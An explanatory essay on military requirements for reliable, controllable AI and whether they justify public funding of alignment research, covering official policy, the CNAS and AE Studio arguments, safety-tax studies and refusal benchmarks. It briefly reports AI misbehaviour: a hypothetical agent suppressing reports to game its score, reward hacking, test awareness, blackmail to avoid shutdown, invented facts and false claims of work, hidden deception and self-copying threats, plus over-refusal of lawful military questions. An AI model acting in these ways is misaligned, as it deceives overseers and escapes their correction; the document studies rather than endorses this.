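# Reliable and controllable AI as a military requirement, and whether it justifies alignment research

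## What defence users ask of AI, and what alignment means

Armed forces and intelligence agencies want artificial intelligence for work such as sorting reports, planning operations and finding targets. Their own rules require such systems to be reliable and stay under human control, but current AI models often fall short of both requirements. Some researchers and policy groups conclude that security budgets should pay for alignment research, which studies how to make an AI system pursue the objectives people intend. Their reasoning, known here as the adoption argument, is that militaries cannot rely on AI without this research. The two main opposing views are that militaries should field AI now and accept imperfect alignment, and that military demand distorts safety research.

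The US government has put the core of the adoption argument in writing. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, a short passage starts from the point that technologists understand large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) in general but "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". That can make any particular system hard to predict, and poor predictability can make advanced AI hard to use in defence or wherever else lives are at stake. Research breakthroughs would therefore let the country get more out of AI in national security. The White House accordingly told the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, to lead a program on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, an instruction that DARPA (2026) cites as a basis for its AI Forge program. (The Pentagon is the Department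 of Defense, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since late 2025.)

The passage gives usefulness as the reason for the research. It does not mention catastrophe or use the word "alignment". The word appears elsewhere in the plan with a different meaning, in a call to test Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points.

It may be possible to predict how a system will behave without being able to explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, because it had a good record. Users might come to trust a model in the same way if it had a long record under steady conditions. But conditions in war change, partly because an enemy works to change them, so a model's past record may be a less reliable guide there.

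### Why nobody can check a neural network line by line

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. If a program sends every message containing the word "submarine" to the naval desk, one line of its code contains that rule, and a reviewer can find the line and check whether the rule is right.

A neural network also runs on code, but the code only describes arithmetic. In the simplest kind, each layer multiplies a list of numbers *x* by a table of numbers *W*, adds another list *b* and applies a simple function *f*, which gives *f*(*Wx* + *b*). A large language model stacks many layers built from operations like this one, and its tables hold billions of numbers, called weights. The weights come from training rather than from a programmer. Over an enormous number of steps, a program runs the network on examples, measures the error *L*, and shifts each weight *w* slightly in the direction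 that reduces the error, replacing *w* with *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *η* sets the size of the step.

The result is a set of numbers that works, with no record of why. Each behaviour depends on many weights that also take part in other behaviours, so a reviewer looking for the submarine rule would not find a line that states it.

Testers cannot try every possible input to a language model. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces can receive 10¹⁰⁰ different messages of only twenty pieces. Ordinary programs also have too many possible inputs to try, but a tester can read the code, see which inputs it handles the same way, and try one from each group. With a neural network, inputs that look alike to a person may produce different results. In its slides on AI testing, CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, warns that small and sometimes undetectable changes in the input alter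 the output, and that many models rarely repeat their outputs. It says comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible for many AI components".

### One missing report

Suppose an intelligence agency uses an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with little supervision, to sort thousands of incoming reports a day and forward the important ones to an analyst. One morning a report of troops moving towards a border does not reach the analyst.

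The agent may have missed it at random, which would make it unreliable. Reliability means performing a stated task correctly, at a stated rate, under stated conditions, and testers can measure it. If the agent handles 3,000 randomly chosen important reports without a miss, they can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in a thousand. This figure holds only while the reports in service resemble those in the test. When a new war breaks out, or a source starts writing in another language, the reports change, which engineers call distribution shift.

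Alternatively, an enemy may have planted a document worded to make the agent file the troop report as a duplicate. An agent that misfiles the report for this reason lacks adversarial robustness, the ability to behave correctly when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. The figure of one in a thousand is not reassuring here, because the enemy does not choose inputs at random and needs only one that works.

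The agent may instead have classed the report as important and still left it out. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise the share of forwarded reports that analysts later marked as correct. Early warnings are often vague or wrong, so forwarding them lowers the score, and training can produce an agent that holds them back. This agent is misaligned because it pursues a high score, while its developers wanted a well-informed analyst. It does not lack skill, and more skill might only make it better at raising the score.

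Such an agent can pass an ordinary acceptance test. For example, the requirement might be to forward 95% of relevant reports, and the test might contain 2,000 of them, including 40 vague early warnings. An agent that drops all 40 and forwards the rest scores 98%, even though the analyst most needed the reports it dropped.

These cases look the same to the analyst, who can see only that a report is missing. Interpretability research tries to find out why a model behaves as it does, often by studying its internal workings, and good methods would help to tell a random miss from a learned habit of leaving things out. Controllability is the operator's ability to direct, correct or stop the system, which here means looking through the rejected reports, overruling the agent or switching it off. Operators can control a misaligned agent if someone notices the problem in time. Once they know what it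 is really pursuing, they may even find it predictable, meaning that they can say in advance what it will do in a given setting.

### How a military system gets approved

The process varies by country and kind of system, but the outline is similar. Future users write requirements, which the contract then states in measurable terms. During test and evaluation, developmental testers check the system against the requirements while its builders can still change it. Operational testers then try it under realistic conditions with the people who will use it.

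*Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), from the Pentagon's AI office (then abbreviated CDAO), sets out four layers of AI testing. Testers examine the model by itself, then the model inside the larger system, then how well the system helps people make decisions, and finally its performance on representative missions against a realistic adversary. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for developmental testers, adds emergent behaviour and "calibrated trust" to what testers examine. Trust is calibrated when operators rely on a system as much as its performance warrants.

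Before the system joins a military network, a senior official must also grant an authority to operate. That official reviews the security evidence and accepts the remaining risk. A weapon also needs a legal review of whether forces can use it within the law of war. The report-sorting agent is not a weapon, so it would normally skip that step.

At every stage somebody compares the system with a standard written beforehand, and that comparison can miss misalignment. A requirement can cover only what its writers thought of. A security review checks whether a system endangers the network and its data, so an agent with the wrong objective may still satisfy every security control.

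### The requirements on paper

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, which require it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A reliable system has explicit, well-defined uses, and testers check its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its service life. A governable system is designed to fulfil its intended function and to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or deactivate it if it shows unintended behaviour. Being able to switch a system off makes it controllable. Requiring it to fulfil its intended function and avoid unintended consequences comes close to requiring alignment, although the word does not appear in any of the five principles.

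NATO followed in October 2021 with six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Its wording on reliability and governability is close to the American text. In November 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on "dependable" AI. It sets duties for staff based on five principles from 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. British systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure, and the people who work with them must understand the systems and their outputs as well as their roles require. Britain's "understanding" and NATO's "explainability" both suggest a need for interpretability, though an agency might try to satisfy either with good training and records.

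The American principles have lost influence since 2020 but have not disappeared. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), traces their history. The Pentagon reaffirmed the principles in 2021, and in 2022 it drew up 64 lines of work to carry them out, under the name Responsible AI. One stated aim was faster adoption, on the reasoning that trust in the systems would overcome hesitancy about using them. The Pentagon had therefore already made a version of the adoption argument, though in support of good practice in general more than alignment research.

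In January, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy with an order to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it. Defense One (2026) noted that the strategy does not mention ethical use. In a speech that month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth redefined "responsible AI" as "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department (DefenseScoop, *'Accelerate like hell'*, 2026). His definition does not include the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves.

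Nine months later, the auditors still described Responsible AI as the Pentagon's way of implementing the 2020 principles. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the responsible-AI office had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) reported that officials acknowledged that weapons and other projects do not always closely follow the guidelines.

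Meanwhile, much of the technical vocabulary returned in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, which requires security agencies to assure that all the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Reliability there means performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness covers performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions, so it includes handling both distribution shift and enemy deception. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The president also directed agencies to prioritise research on all four properties. This is about as favourable to the adoption argument as official language gets, though the memorandum itself provides no money.

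Purchasing rules also require honesty. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes contract templates from October 2026 for enforcing an earlier presidential order. The order requires language models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. If an analyst asked about troop movements and the evidence was thin, an agent that followed this rule would say so. It is less clear whether the rule applies when the agent never forwards a report and the analyst never asks about it.

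### Two meanings of alignment

The Pentagon's AI office has defined alignment in terms of human preferences or values. Many researchers define it more narrowly, as a system pursuing the objectives its developers or operators intend. The report-sorting agent that protects its score is misaligned under both definitions, so the difference is easy to overlook.

The narrow and wider senses of alignment differ when the order itself is bad. Suppose a commander tells the agent to forward only reports that support an attack already planned. An agent aligned in the narrow sense complies. Alignment in the wider sense also requires asking whether the objective is good, and by whose values. Aligning the agent with the commander's preferences raises a further difficulty, because the commander may well prefer the one-sided selection. A model that satisfies that preference is sycophantic, meaning it tells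 users what they want to hear instead of what the evidence supports.

"Steerability" in the White House memorandum is the closest official match to the narrow definition of alignment. It means the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues "a given set of objectives". Under the narrow definition, those objectives can be the developer's or the operator's, and the two can conflict. If a developer trains a model to refuse certain lawful orders, the model is aligned with the developer's intentions but misaligned with the operator's. The memorandum favours the operator. It stresses the chain of command and requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a system that forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

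The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026 (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). President Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to call all AI "super intelligence". Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, points out that the new name does not reflect a technical milestone. Researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems that exceed human intelligence in general, and much of the worry about catastrophic misalignment concerns such systems.

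Loose vocabulary matters more in the January 2026 strategy, where the Pentagon accepts the risks of "imperfect alignment" without defining the term. It could mean occasional errors, political slant, or a system that pursues an objective nobody gave it. Commanders have much more practice planning around equipment that fails at a known rate than around equipment whose failures depend on the objective it pursues.

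## The case that alignment research makes military AI usable

The White House wrote only a few sentences on the adoption argument. Advocates outside government have written far more, and some of them would benefit if agencies acted on it.

Judd Rosenblatt is chief executive of AE Studio, a consulting company that also does alignment research. In February 2025 he urged Washington, in *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI* (Rosenblatt, 2025), to stop treating alignment as a cost. He and Cameron Berg, a research director at AE Studio, then made a more military version of the case in *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?* (Rosenblatt and Berg, 2025), which The Wall Street Journal (2025) published on 1 December. The newspaper also published his "How to Beat China and Make AI Safe" in July 2026. AE Studio runs *AICRAFT*, a DARPA-funded project that lends engineers to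 alignment researchers. It also advertises that the Pentagon's AI office has deemed one of the company's methods "awardable", a step towards selling it to the government.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the most careful version of this case in March 2026, in *Off Target*, a working paper by Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that funds much AI safety research, paid for the paper, though CNAS says it kept full editorial control.

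Put together, their argument runs like this:

1. Users cannot depend on AI that they cannot predict or steer. The White House, CNAS and Rosenblatt all hold this.
2. A model can learn an objective that nobody intended, and ordinary testing may miss it. CNAS explains why in most detail. Rosenblatt and Berg point to sleeper agents, models with hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off.
3. As models improve, trust replaces capability as the limit on their use. This is the central forecast of CNAS.
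4. Commercial developers will invest too little in the research that would justify such trust. CNAS and Rosenblatt and Berg both say so.
5. Security agencies should therefore pay for it.

Rosenblatt adds a bolder claim, that alignment research makes models more capable. The five steps do not depend on it.

### Why a better model may not help

The Center for AI Policy's *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024) compares misaligned AI to a missile that explodes on its launch pad. Some of its examples support this comparison only weakly, such as chatbots that invent peace treaties or a military system that might confuse North Korea with Italy. These are mistakes that a more capable model would probably make less often. If every problem were of this kind, agencies could wait for the next model.

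CNAS therefore separates misalignment from ordinary unreliability, which militaries have long dealt with. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot battery's software let through a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Decades of testing have handled such faults reasonably well in conventional software. CNAS argues that misalignment differs in three ways.

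As with the report-sorting agent, greater capability does not correct a wrong objective, and it can make the outcome worse. If a targeting system has learned to look for the wrong targets, making it more capable makes it better at finding them.

The fault can also stay hidden in testing. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on obstacle courses where a coin always lay at the right-hand end. The agent reached the coin every time. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right rather than to get the coin, and testing on the original courses could not have revealed the difference.

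Some newer models create a further difficulty because they recognise tests. On some alignment evaluations, Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be under test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. A good score may therefore partly reflect how the model behaves when it suspects a test.

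Careless buyers could make this worse. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes openly mentions a plan to deceive. CNAS warns that if agencies penalise such passages, developers may train models to stop writing them while the deception continues.

Errors from misalignment also tend to accumulate more than random errors do. Suppose a supply planner misjudges each delivery by one ton, at random in either direction. After 10,000 deliveries the errors mostly cancel, leaving a typical net error of about √10,000, or 100 tons. If the planner always errs by one ton in favour of the same depot, the net error is 10,000 tons.

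This last difference is less clear-cut than the others. Ordinary faults can also build up in one direction, as with the Patriot at Dhahran, whose clock drifted further the longer the battery ran. But a misaligned system might also work against attempts to correct it, which CNAS considers more likely than in a merely unreliable one. The most dramatic evidence comes from staged experiments, including one in which models blackmailed an executive to avoid shutdown. CNAS accepts that misbehaviour has so far been milder in real use, but it does occur. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 on conversations representative of real use, the model sometimes knowingly invented facts or claimed to have done things it had not.

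### When trust becomes the limit

Agencies already protect themselves from untrustworthy models by restricting them. A model that analyses intelligence sees only some of the data, a planning model cannot give orders, and a model for cyber operations runs in a sealed environment under human supervision. Each restriction also makes the model less useful. CNAS expects more pressure to lift these restrictions as models improve, because limiting a more capable model's access wastes more of its ability.

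CNAS writes in one place that trust "will" become the binding constraint and in another that alignment "may" become it. The weaker wording fits the evidence better. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 were especially prone to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend. Later models from both companies were more capable and misbehaved less. If developers can continue this pattern, trust could rise along with capability.

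CNAS worries most about two uses, because a failure in either might be impossible to reverse. A model with strong hacking skills could copy itself to outside computers, beyond its operators' reach. A model that helps build its successors could pass on its own faults, for example through the training data it writes. Both dangers are close to what people usually mean by catastrophic risk, so at least this version of the adoption argument covers more than keeping equipment in working order.

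The claim that companies underinvest in alignment rests on their incentives. CNAS grants that developers have a commercial reason to work on alignment, since poor alignment could limit what their products can do. But developers also compete for market share, with hundreds of billions of dollars in company value at stake, which makes it hard to move scarce researchers and computing power to problems that may arrive later. The blog post *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) similarly argues that safety will become critical to usefulness as models act more on their own, but that markets and technical work both take time to catch up.

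Nobody in this debate estimates the size of the shortfall. CNAS says outsiders can hardly judge whether a developer's alignment work is adequate, which makes underinvestment difficult to confirm or rule out. Rosenblatt and Berg say the neglected security problems lack commercial importance, but two of the properties they list as needing work, reliable shutdown and stable long-term objectives, are ones a bank would want if it left an AI agent running for weeks. The case for public money is stronger where there is no civilian customer, as with models that must resist a hostile state or work under rules for the use of force.

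The advocates also want different amounts of government action. Rosenblatt and Berg would fund neglected research directly, require major Pentagon AI contractors to devote computing power to alignment, and set up research zones with alignment requirements on federal land. CNAS makes eight recommendations, and research funding is only one of them. It also recommends that agencies run exercises in which a human team plays a model working against its operators, and that they consider buying from at least two independent developers so that one model can check another. These measures would help even if the research failed, and the better they worked, the less an agency would need to trust any single model.

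### Why war is a hard case

CNAS suggests that misalignment may be more likely in national security than elsewhere, partly because enemies try to cause distribution shift, where conditions differ from those in training. Strictly speaking, war would more often expose misalignment that already exists. For example, an agent trained in a game where the coin was always on the right learned to go right instead of to get the coin, so it had the wrong objective before anyone moved the coin.

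CNAS's other reason is that a model in a military setting might imitate the rogue AI in stories from its training data. Some evidence suggests that such stories make models more likely to misbehave, and many of them are about military AI turning on its operators. The idea is speculative, and CNAS notes that there is little research on whether military settings change a model's behaviour.

A more practical problem is that developers have trained their models for civilian life, often to be helpful, honest and harmless. An intelligence officer must withhold information from colleagues without clearance, which is unhelpful. Operational security can require deceiving an enemy, which is dishonest, and soldiers use force, which is harmful. A military model would need to do these things only when authorised. That is harder to train than a general habit, because whether the model should comply with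 a request can depend on who makes it.

The mismatch shows up when models refuse to answer. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions written by US Army veterans. The share answered ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 66.7% for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models. They asked the veterans for realistic questions that a model might flag as unsafe, so the rates do not describe everyday military use. EdgeRunner's own military version of a small OpenAI model answered 3.0% of the questions, the same as the original, so military training had not removed the refusals.

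Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR 2025*, found far fewer refusals when they gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The low rate is unsurprising, since they had screened the questions for violence and asked only which of three answers matched the rule. The refusals tended to involve serious matters, such as when troops may engage or how they must treat detainees, and words like "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger some of them. The count may be too high, because any reply that didn't match one of the three options counted as a refusal. That might explain why DeepSeek R1, the most forthcoming public model in EdgeRunner's test, was recorded as refusing questions in nine of the twelve categories.

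These refusals complicate the adoption argument because a model that refuses a soldier's lawful question may be working as its developer intended. FitzGerald and colleagues want specialised military models that never refuse, but such models would also answer unlawful requests. Training them to distinguish lawful requests from unlawful ones is an alignment problem, and a harder one than removing refusals.

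### Whether alignment adds capability

Many people in the field speak of an "alignment tax", the performance a model loses when developers make it safer. Rosenblatt argues that making a model safer often improves its performance instead. The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training then pushes the first model towards answers that score well. Developers began using RLHF to make models less toxic and kept it largely because it made the models much better assistants.

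RLHF shows that a technique from alignment research can be worth the investment. It is weaker evidence that aligned models are more capable, because AE Studio itself says that RLHF shapes behaviour without aligning the underlying model. In one failure described by CNAS, a robotic arm was supposed to learn to grasp objects from the feedback of people watching through a camera. It instead learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

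Rosenblatt's other main example is the F-16. In Rosenblatt's account, reformers insisted on a light, agile fighter, military leaders thought them naive, and the aircraft went on to outperform heavier rivals. But physics explains why low weight helps an aircraft turn and climb. The example shows that a constraint can improve performance, but it doesn't establish whether alignment is that kind of constraint.

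*Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* is nearly the same essay as the military version, but addressed to the alignment community and with solar power in place of the F-16. Solar panels fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to under $0.30 after long investment. The solar example better supports the case for public funding, since a technology that starts out expensive needs a subsidy more than one that pays off immediately. The solar version also has a footnote, absent from the military version, which says that such methods are "highly unlikely to be sufficient for aligning superintelligent systems" and that more capable models may find new ways around human oversight. A reader commented that companies might pass off capability work as safety work to collect alignment subsidies.

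Rosenblatt's ten research examples show why that is a fair worry. Several report better results in mathematics or planning after a model received feedback on each step or revised its own answers. Those gains are useful, but they do not show whether a model pursues the objective its developers intended. Another example, by Lin and colleagues, reduces the alignment tax by averaging a model's weights from before and after RLHF. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Lin and colleagues with the first comprehensive study of the tax, which found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering.

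Later work measures the cost directly. *SAVeR²* (2026), from November, defines the change in reasoning ability as

Δ = *J*(*θ*) − *J*(*θ*₀),

where *J* is performance on reasoning tasks, *θ*₀ stands for the model's weights before safety training and *θ* for its weights afterwards. If Δ is below zero, the model has paid a tax. Rosenblatt's claim is that Δ is often above zero.

In *Safety Tax* (2025), safety training lowered reasoning accuracy on three benchmarks, and the training method that improved safety more also reduced accuracy more. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) shows that the loss can vary widely between models. Stronger alignment lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, on a school mathematics test from 82.2 to 65.5. The same setting lowered the score of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B only from 57.0 to 54.7. Both models improved on a test of truthfulness, by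 about five and seven points. An intelligence agency might accept Llama's small loss in exchange for better truthfulness, but not Qwen's larger one.

Researchers have tried to reduce the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes attempts to build better training data or to freeze the weights that matter most for reasoning, and *SAVeR²* is another attempt. On this evidence, the tax varies a good deal and is sometimes close to zero, but no general gain has appeared yet. Much of this work concerns refusing harmful requests, however, so it does not show how large the tax would be for giving a model the right objective.

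Rosenblatt's July 2026 article relies on a newer method called GRAM. According to AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*, a company newsletter, the article proposes that America build the world's most capable open-weight model (one that anybody can download) and remove its dangerous knowledge before release. The article's thesis, according to the company's *Media & writing* page, is that alignment "improves capability while cordoning off dangerous knowledge".

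*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes how GRAM works. Researchers from AE Studio and Anthropic, including Rosenblatt, added small modules to a network, one for each sensitive subject. When the network trained on virology texts, for example, they always updated the virology module but updated the shared weights only part of the time. Knowledge of virology therefore collected in that module, which an operator could later delete.

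In a test on children's stories, GRAM did as well on general material as an ordinary model 94% of the way through its training, a score of 0.94. It scored much lower on topics whose modules the researchers had removed, 0.61 in one case. Larger GRAM models, trained on real texts about virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, also stayed close to the ordinary model on general material. The method can therefore produce several versions of a model from one training run with little loss of general performance, though it does not improve general capability.

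According to the newsletter, the removal held when simulated attackers tried to train the knowledge back in. The attackers had about half a million tokens (word pieces) of text, and Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data or computing power would recover part of the knowledge. A foreign intelligence service would have much more of both. The largest model they tested had 5 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models. Roland and colleagues call the research preliminary and say that Anthropic has not applied it to its production models.

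GRAM also may not count as alignment. *Position* (2026), subtitled "Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment", lists filtering the training data as a form of capability control, and GRAM imitates the effect of filtering. GRAM limits what a model knows, so an agent that hides vague early warnings to protect its score would still hide them after an operator deleted its virology module.

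The adoption argument does not depend on Rosenblatt's bolder claim that alignment makes products better, because an agency may prefer a slightly weaker model that it can trust with more data and authority. The claim matters more to the question of who should pay for alignment research. If alignment made products better, companies would have reason to fund it themselves. Rosenblatt could reply that rivals benefit from published research, so each company funds less than the industry as a whole would want. That is a sound argument for public funding, but it relies on benefits that companies cannot keep to themselves.

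### The comparison with China

Rosenblatt and Berg say that American defence procurement treats alignment as an afterthought while "China is moving systematically". They cite an $8.2 billion Chinese fund for the AI industry, a 2017 government plan that calls for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI, and Chinese strategists who want systems to stay under operational command.

This compares Chinese aims with American purchasing. The Pentagon has required reliable and governable AI since 2020, and the president's June 2026 memorandum calls for much the same properties as the Chinese plan. If official language counts as progress, both countries have made progress. The fund is for the AI industry in general, and Rosenblatt and Berg do not say how much of it, if any, goes to alignment.

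According to a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review, Xi Jinping said in July that the world must "ensure that AI is always under human control". In 2025, Chinese authorities updated their AI safety framework, and a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai tested 18 language models for severe risks. All of this is civilian policy and research, so it is weak evidence of what the Chinese military requires of the systems it buys.

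CNAS reports that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants to use language models across its command and intelligence systems, but does not claim that the PLA leads in aligning them. CNAS cites on this point *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), in which Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examines Chinese views of the technical challenges facing AI warfare. Chinese writing about these challenges may show that experts there take control seriously or that their forces are struggling with it, so it is weak evidence that China is ahead. The China comparison mainly adds urgency to the adoption argument, since an American commander would need dependable AI even if China had made no progress.

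## The case for fielding AI first and accepting imperfect alignment

Competition with China can also support the opposite conclusion, that forces should start using AI before researchers have made it trustworthy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took this view in the Department of War's 9 January 2026 strategy. He wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, so "speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not estimate either risk, but there is a good case for his view.

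One argument for fielding AI first is that thorough testing can leave a military with an outdated model. If a test takes a year and developers release better models every few months, any model that passes will already be out of date. It may also behave worse than its successors. OpenAI's o3 was more prone to reward hacking than the company's later models, so a force that spent a year testing o3 could have ended up with a less aligned model than a force that kept upgrading.

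Wide use can also reveal faults that testers miss. Hegseth wants to give leading AI models to all three million Pentagon staff, military and civilian. If each used a model once a day, a fault that occurs once in a million uses would appear about three times a day. A laboratory test of 3,000 cases would almost certainly not reveal it.

A cautious force also goes without the benefits of AI while it waits. One mundane benefit is faster paperwork. Congress required about 1,400 reports from the Pentagon in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, and Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told Fortune (2026) that AI has greatly cut the time they take to write. Faster targeting matters more in war. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through a platform called Maven, to produce and rank roughly 1,000 targets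 in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. It puts the tempo at more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These figures do not show how many of the targets were correct.

Whether to field a system now or test it for longer depends on what a failure would cost. Suppose that *d* more days of testing would lower the chance of a serious failure from *p*₀ to *p*₁, that such a failure would cost *L*, and that each day without the system costs *b*. More testing is worthwhile if

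(*p*₀ − *p*₁)*L* > *bd*.

If a tool saves $100,000 a day, delaying it for a 30-day test costs $3 million. If the test makes a $10 million mistake ten percentage points less likely, it reduces expected losses by $1 million, so the force should field the tool at once. If the mistake would cost $1 billion, the same test reduces expected losses by $100 million and is well worth the delay.

Hegseth in effect claims that the risks of moving too slowly usually outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment. That is plausible for drafting reports, but his strategy applies the same presumption in favour of speed to AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where a mistake can kill people. The presumption is weakest for failures that nobody can undo, such as a model copying itself to computers beyond its operators' reach, because a later update would come too late.

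### What the strategy orders

Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to make arrangements with suppliers so that it can deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. He made this a "primary procurement criterion", so a supplier that cannot keep up should lose business. He also launched seven "pace-setting projects", including one on agents for planning and battle, and gave each six months to show its users a first working version. Contractors must build AI systems from parts that other companies can replace. This requirement is meant to speed up upgrades, but it would also make a misbehaving model easier to replace.

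Officials must track how fast the projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. Future funding will depend mainly on usage and mission impact. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their budgets. An officer who delays a system for another month of tests will therefore report worse numbers, at least at first. If the tests prevent a failure, that benefit may not appear in the numbers.

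A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Hegseth wanted it to deal with "blockers", and his list of problem areas includes security authorisations and "test and evaluation and certification". Data sharing is on the same list, and he clearly wants more of that, so he may have meant obstacles to quick testing rather than testing itself, but the board's power covers both. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles were set out in a departmental memorandum, not in statute, so in theory the board could waive those too.

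Kane and Chaudhry are critical of the strategy, but they think many of the barriers the Pentagon has removed should have gone long ago. They object that the Pentagon has not built the staff, policies and infrastructure to replace those barriers.

### A model that answers truthfully and accepts any lawful order

The strategy sets its own standard for a dependable model. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth rejected models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and models whose makers restrict lawful military uses. The strategy made objectivity another primary criterion for buying models and gave the AI office 90 days to produce benchmarks for it. It also gave the Pentagon's acquisition chief 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts, a demand at the centre of the department's dispute with Anthropic.

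This idea addresses a real reliability problem. A commander cannot rely on a model that may refuse a lawful order, or a supplier that may change its rules during a war. When EdgeRunner AI put veterans' questions to public models, even the model that answered the most left a third unanswered. In effect, Hegseth was asking for models aligned with the operator instead of the developer, so his strategy demanded a form of alignment even though it accepted imperfect alignment elsewhere.

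Neither standard would catch most of the failures that alignment researchers study. An objectivity benchmark checks a model's answers to questions, so the report-sorting agent that holds back early warnings could pass it. "Any lawful use" is the company's promise about how the Pentagon may use a model, so a model could learn the wrong objective without the company breaking that promise.

A model can also be free of ideology and still make things up. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Newer models may do better, but an objectivity benchmark would need to measure invented answers as well as political slant.

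### The offices that would check

Fielding AI early is less dangerous if someone monitors it afterwards and can act on what they find. Much of that work belongs to the AI office's Responsible AI Division. Officials told GAO that the division's task was to speed up adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, which would support Hegseth's strategy. But officials do not expect to fill the division's seven vacant posts while they restructure the AI office. In 2025 the Pentagon placed that office under its research and engineering chief. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes, a senior official there, says the change has helped the office move "much more quickly".

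The department also has a council where its parts can work through Responsible AI problems together. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of GAO's October findings. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a generative AI toolkit. Four parts of the department told the auditors that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The council now meets again but still has no charter. As of April 2026, the AI office's records listed 29 of the 64 lines of work in the 2022 Responsible AI plan as incomplete.

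GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and four had not identified any operational risks. The Marine Corps said Responsible AI tools were unavailable on its classified systems, and the Air Force said suppliers disclosed too little about their models.

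The survey took place in summer 2025, so Hegseth's strategy did not cause these gaps. Ten uses are too few to represent the department, which had counted 378 by February 2026 and expected the true number to be higher. Still, a policy of fielding first relies heavily on monitoring, and for three of the ten uses the survey got no confirmation that monitoring would happen. The Pentagon agreed to write a charter for the council and address the staff shortage, but GAO lists both recommendations as open.

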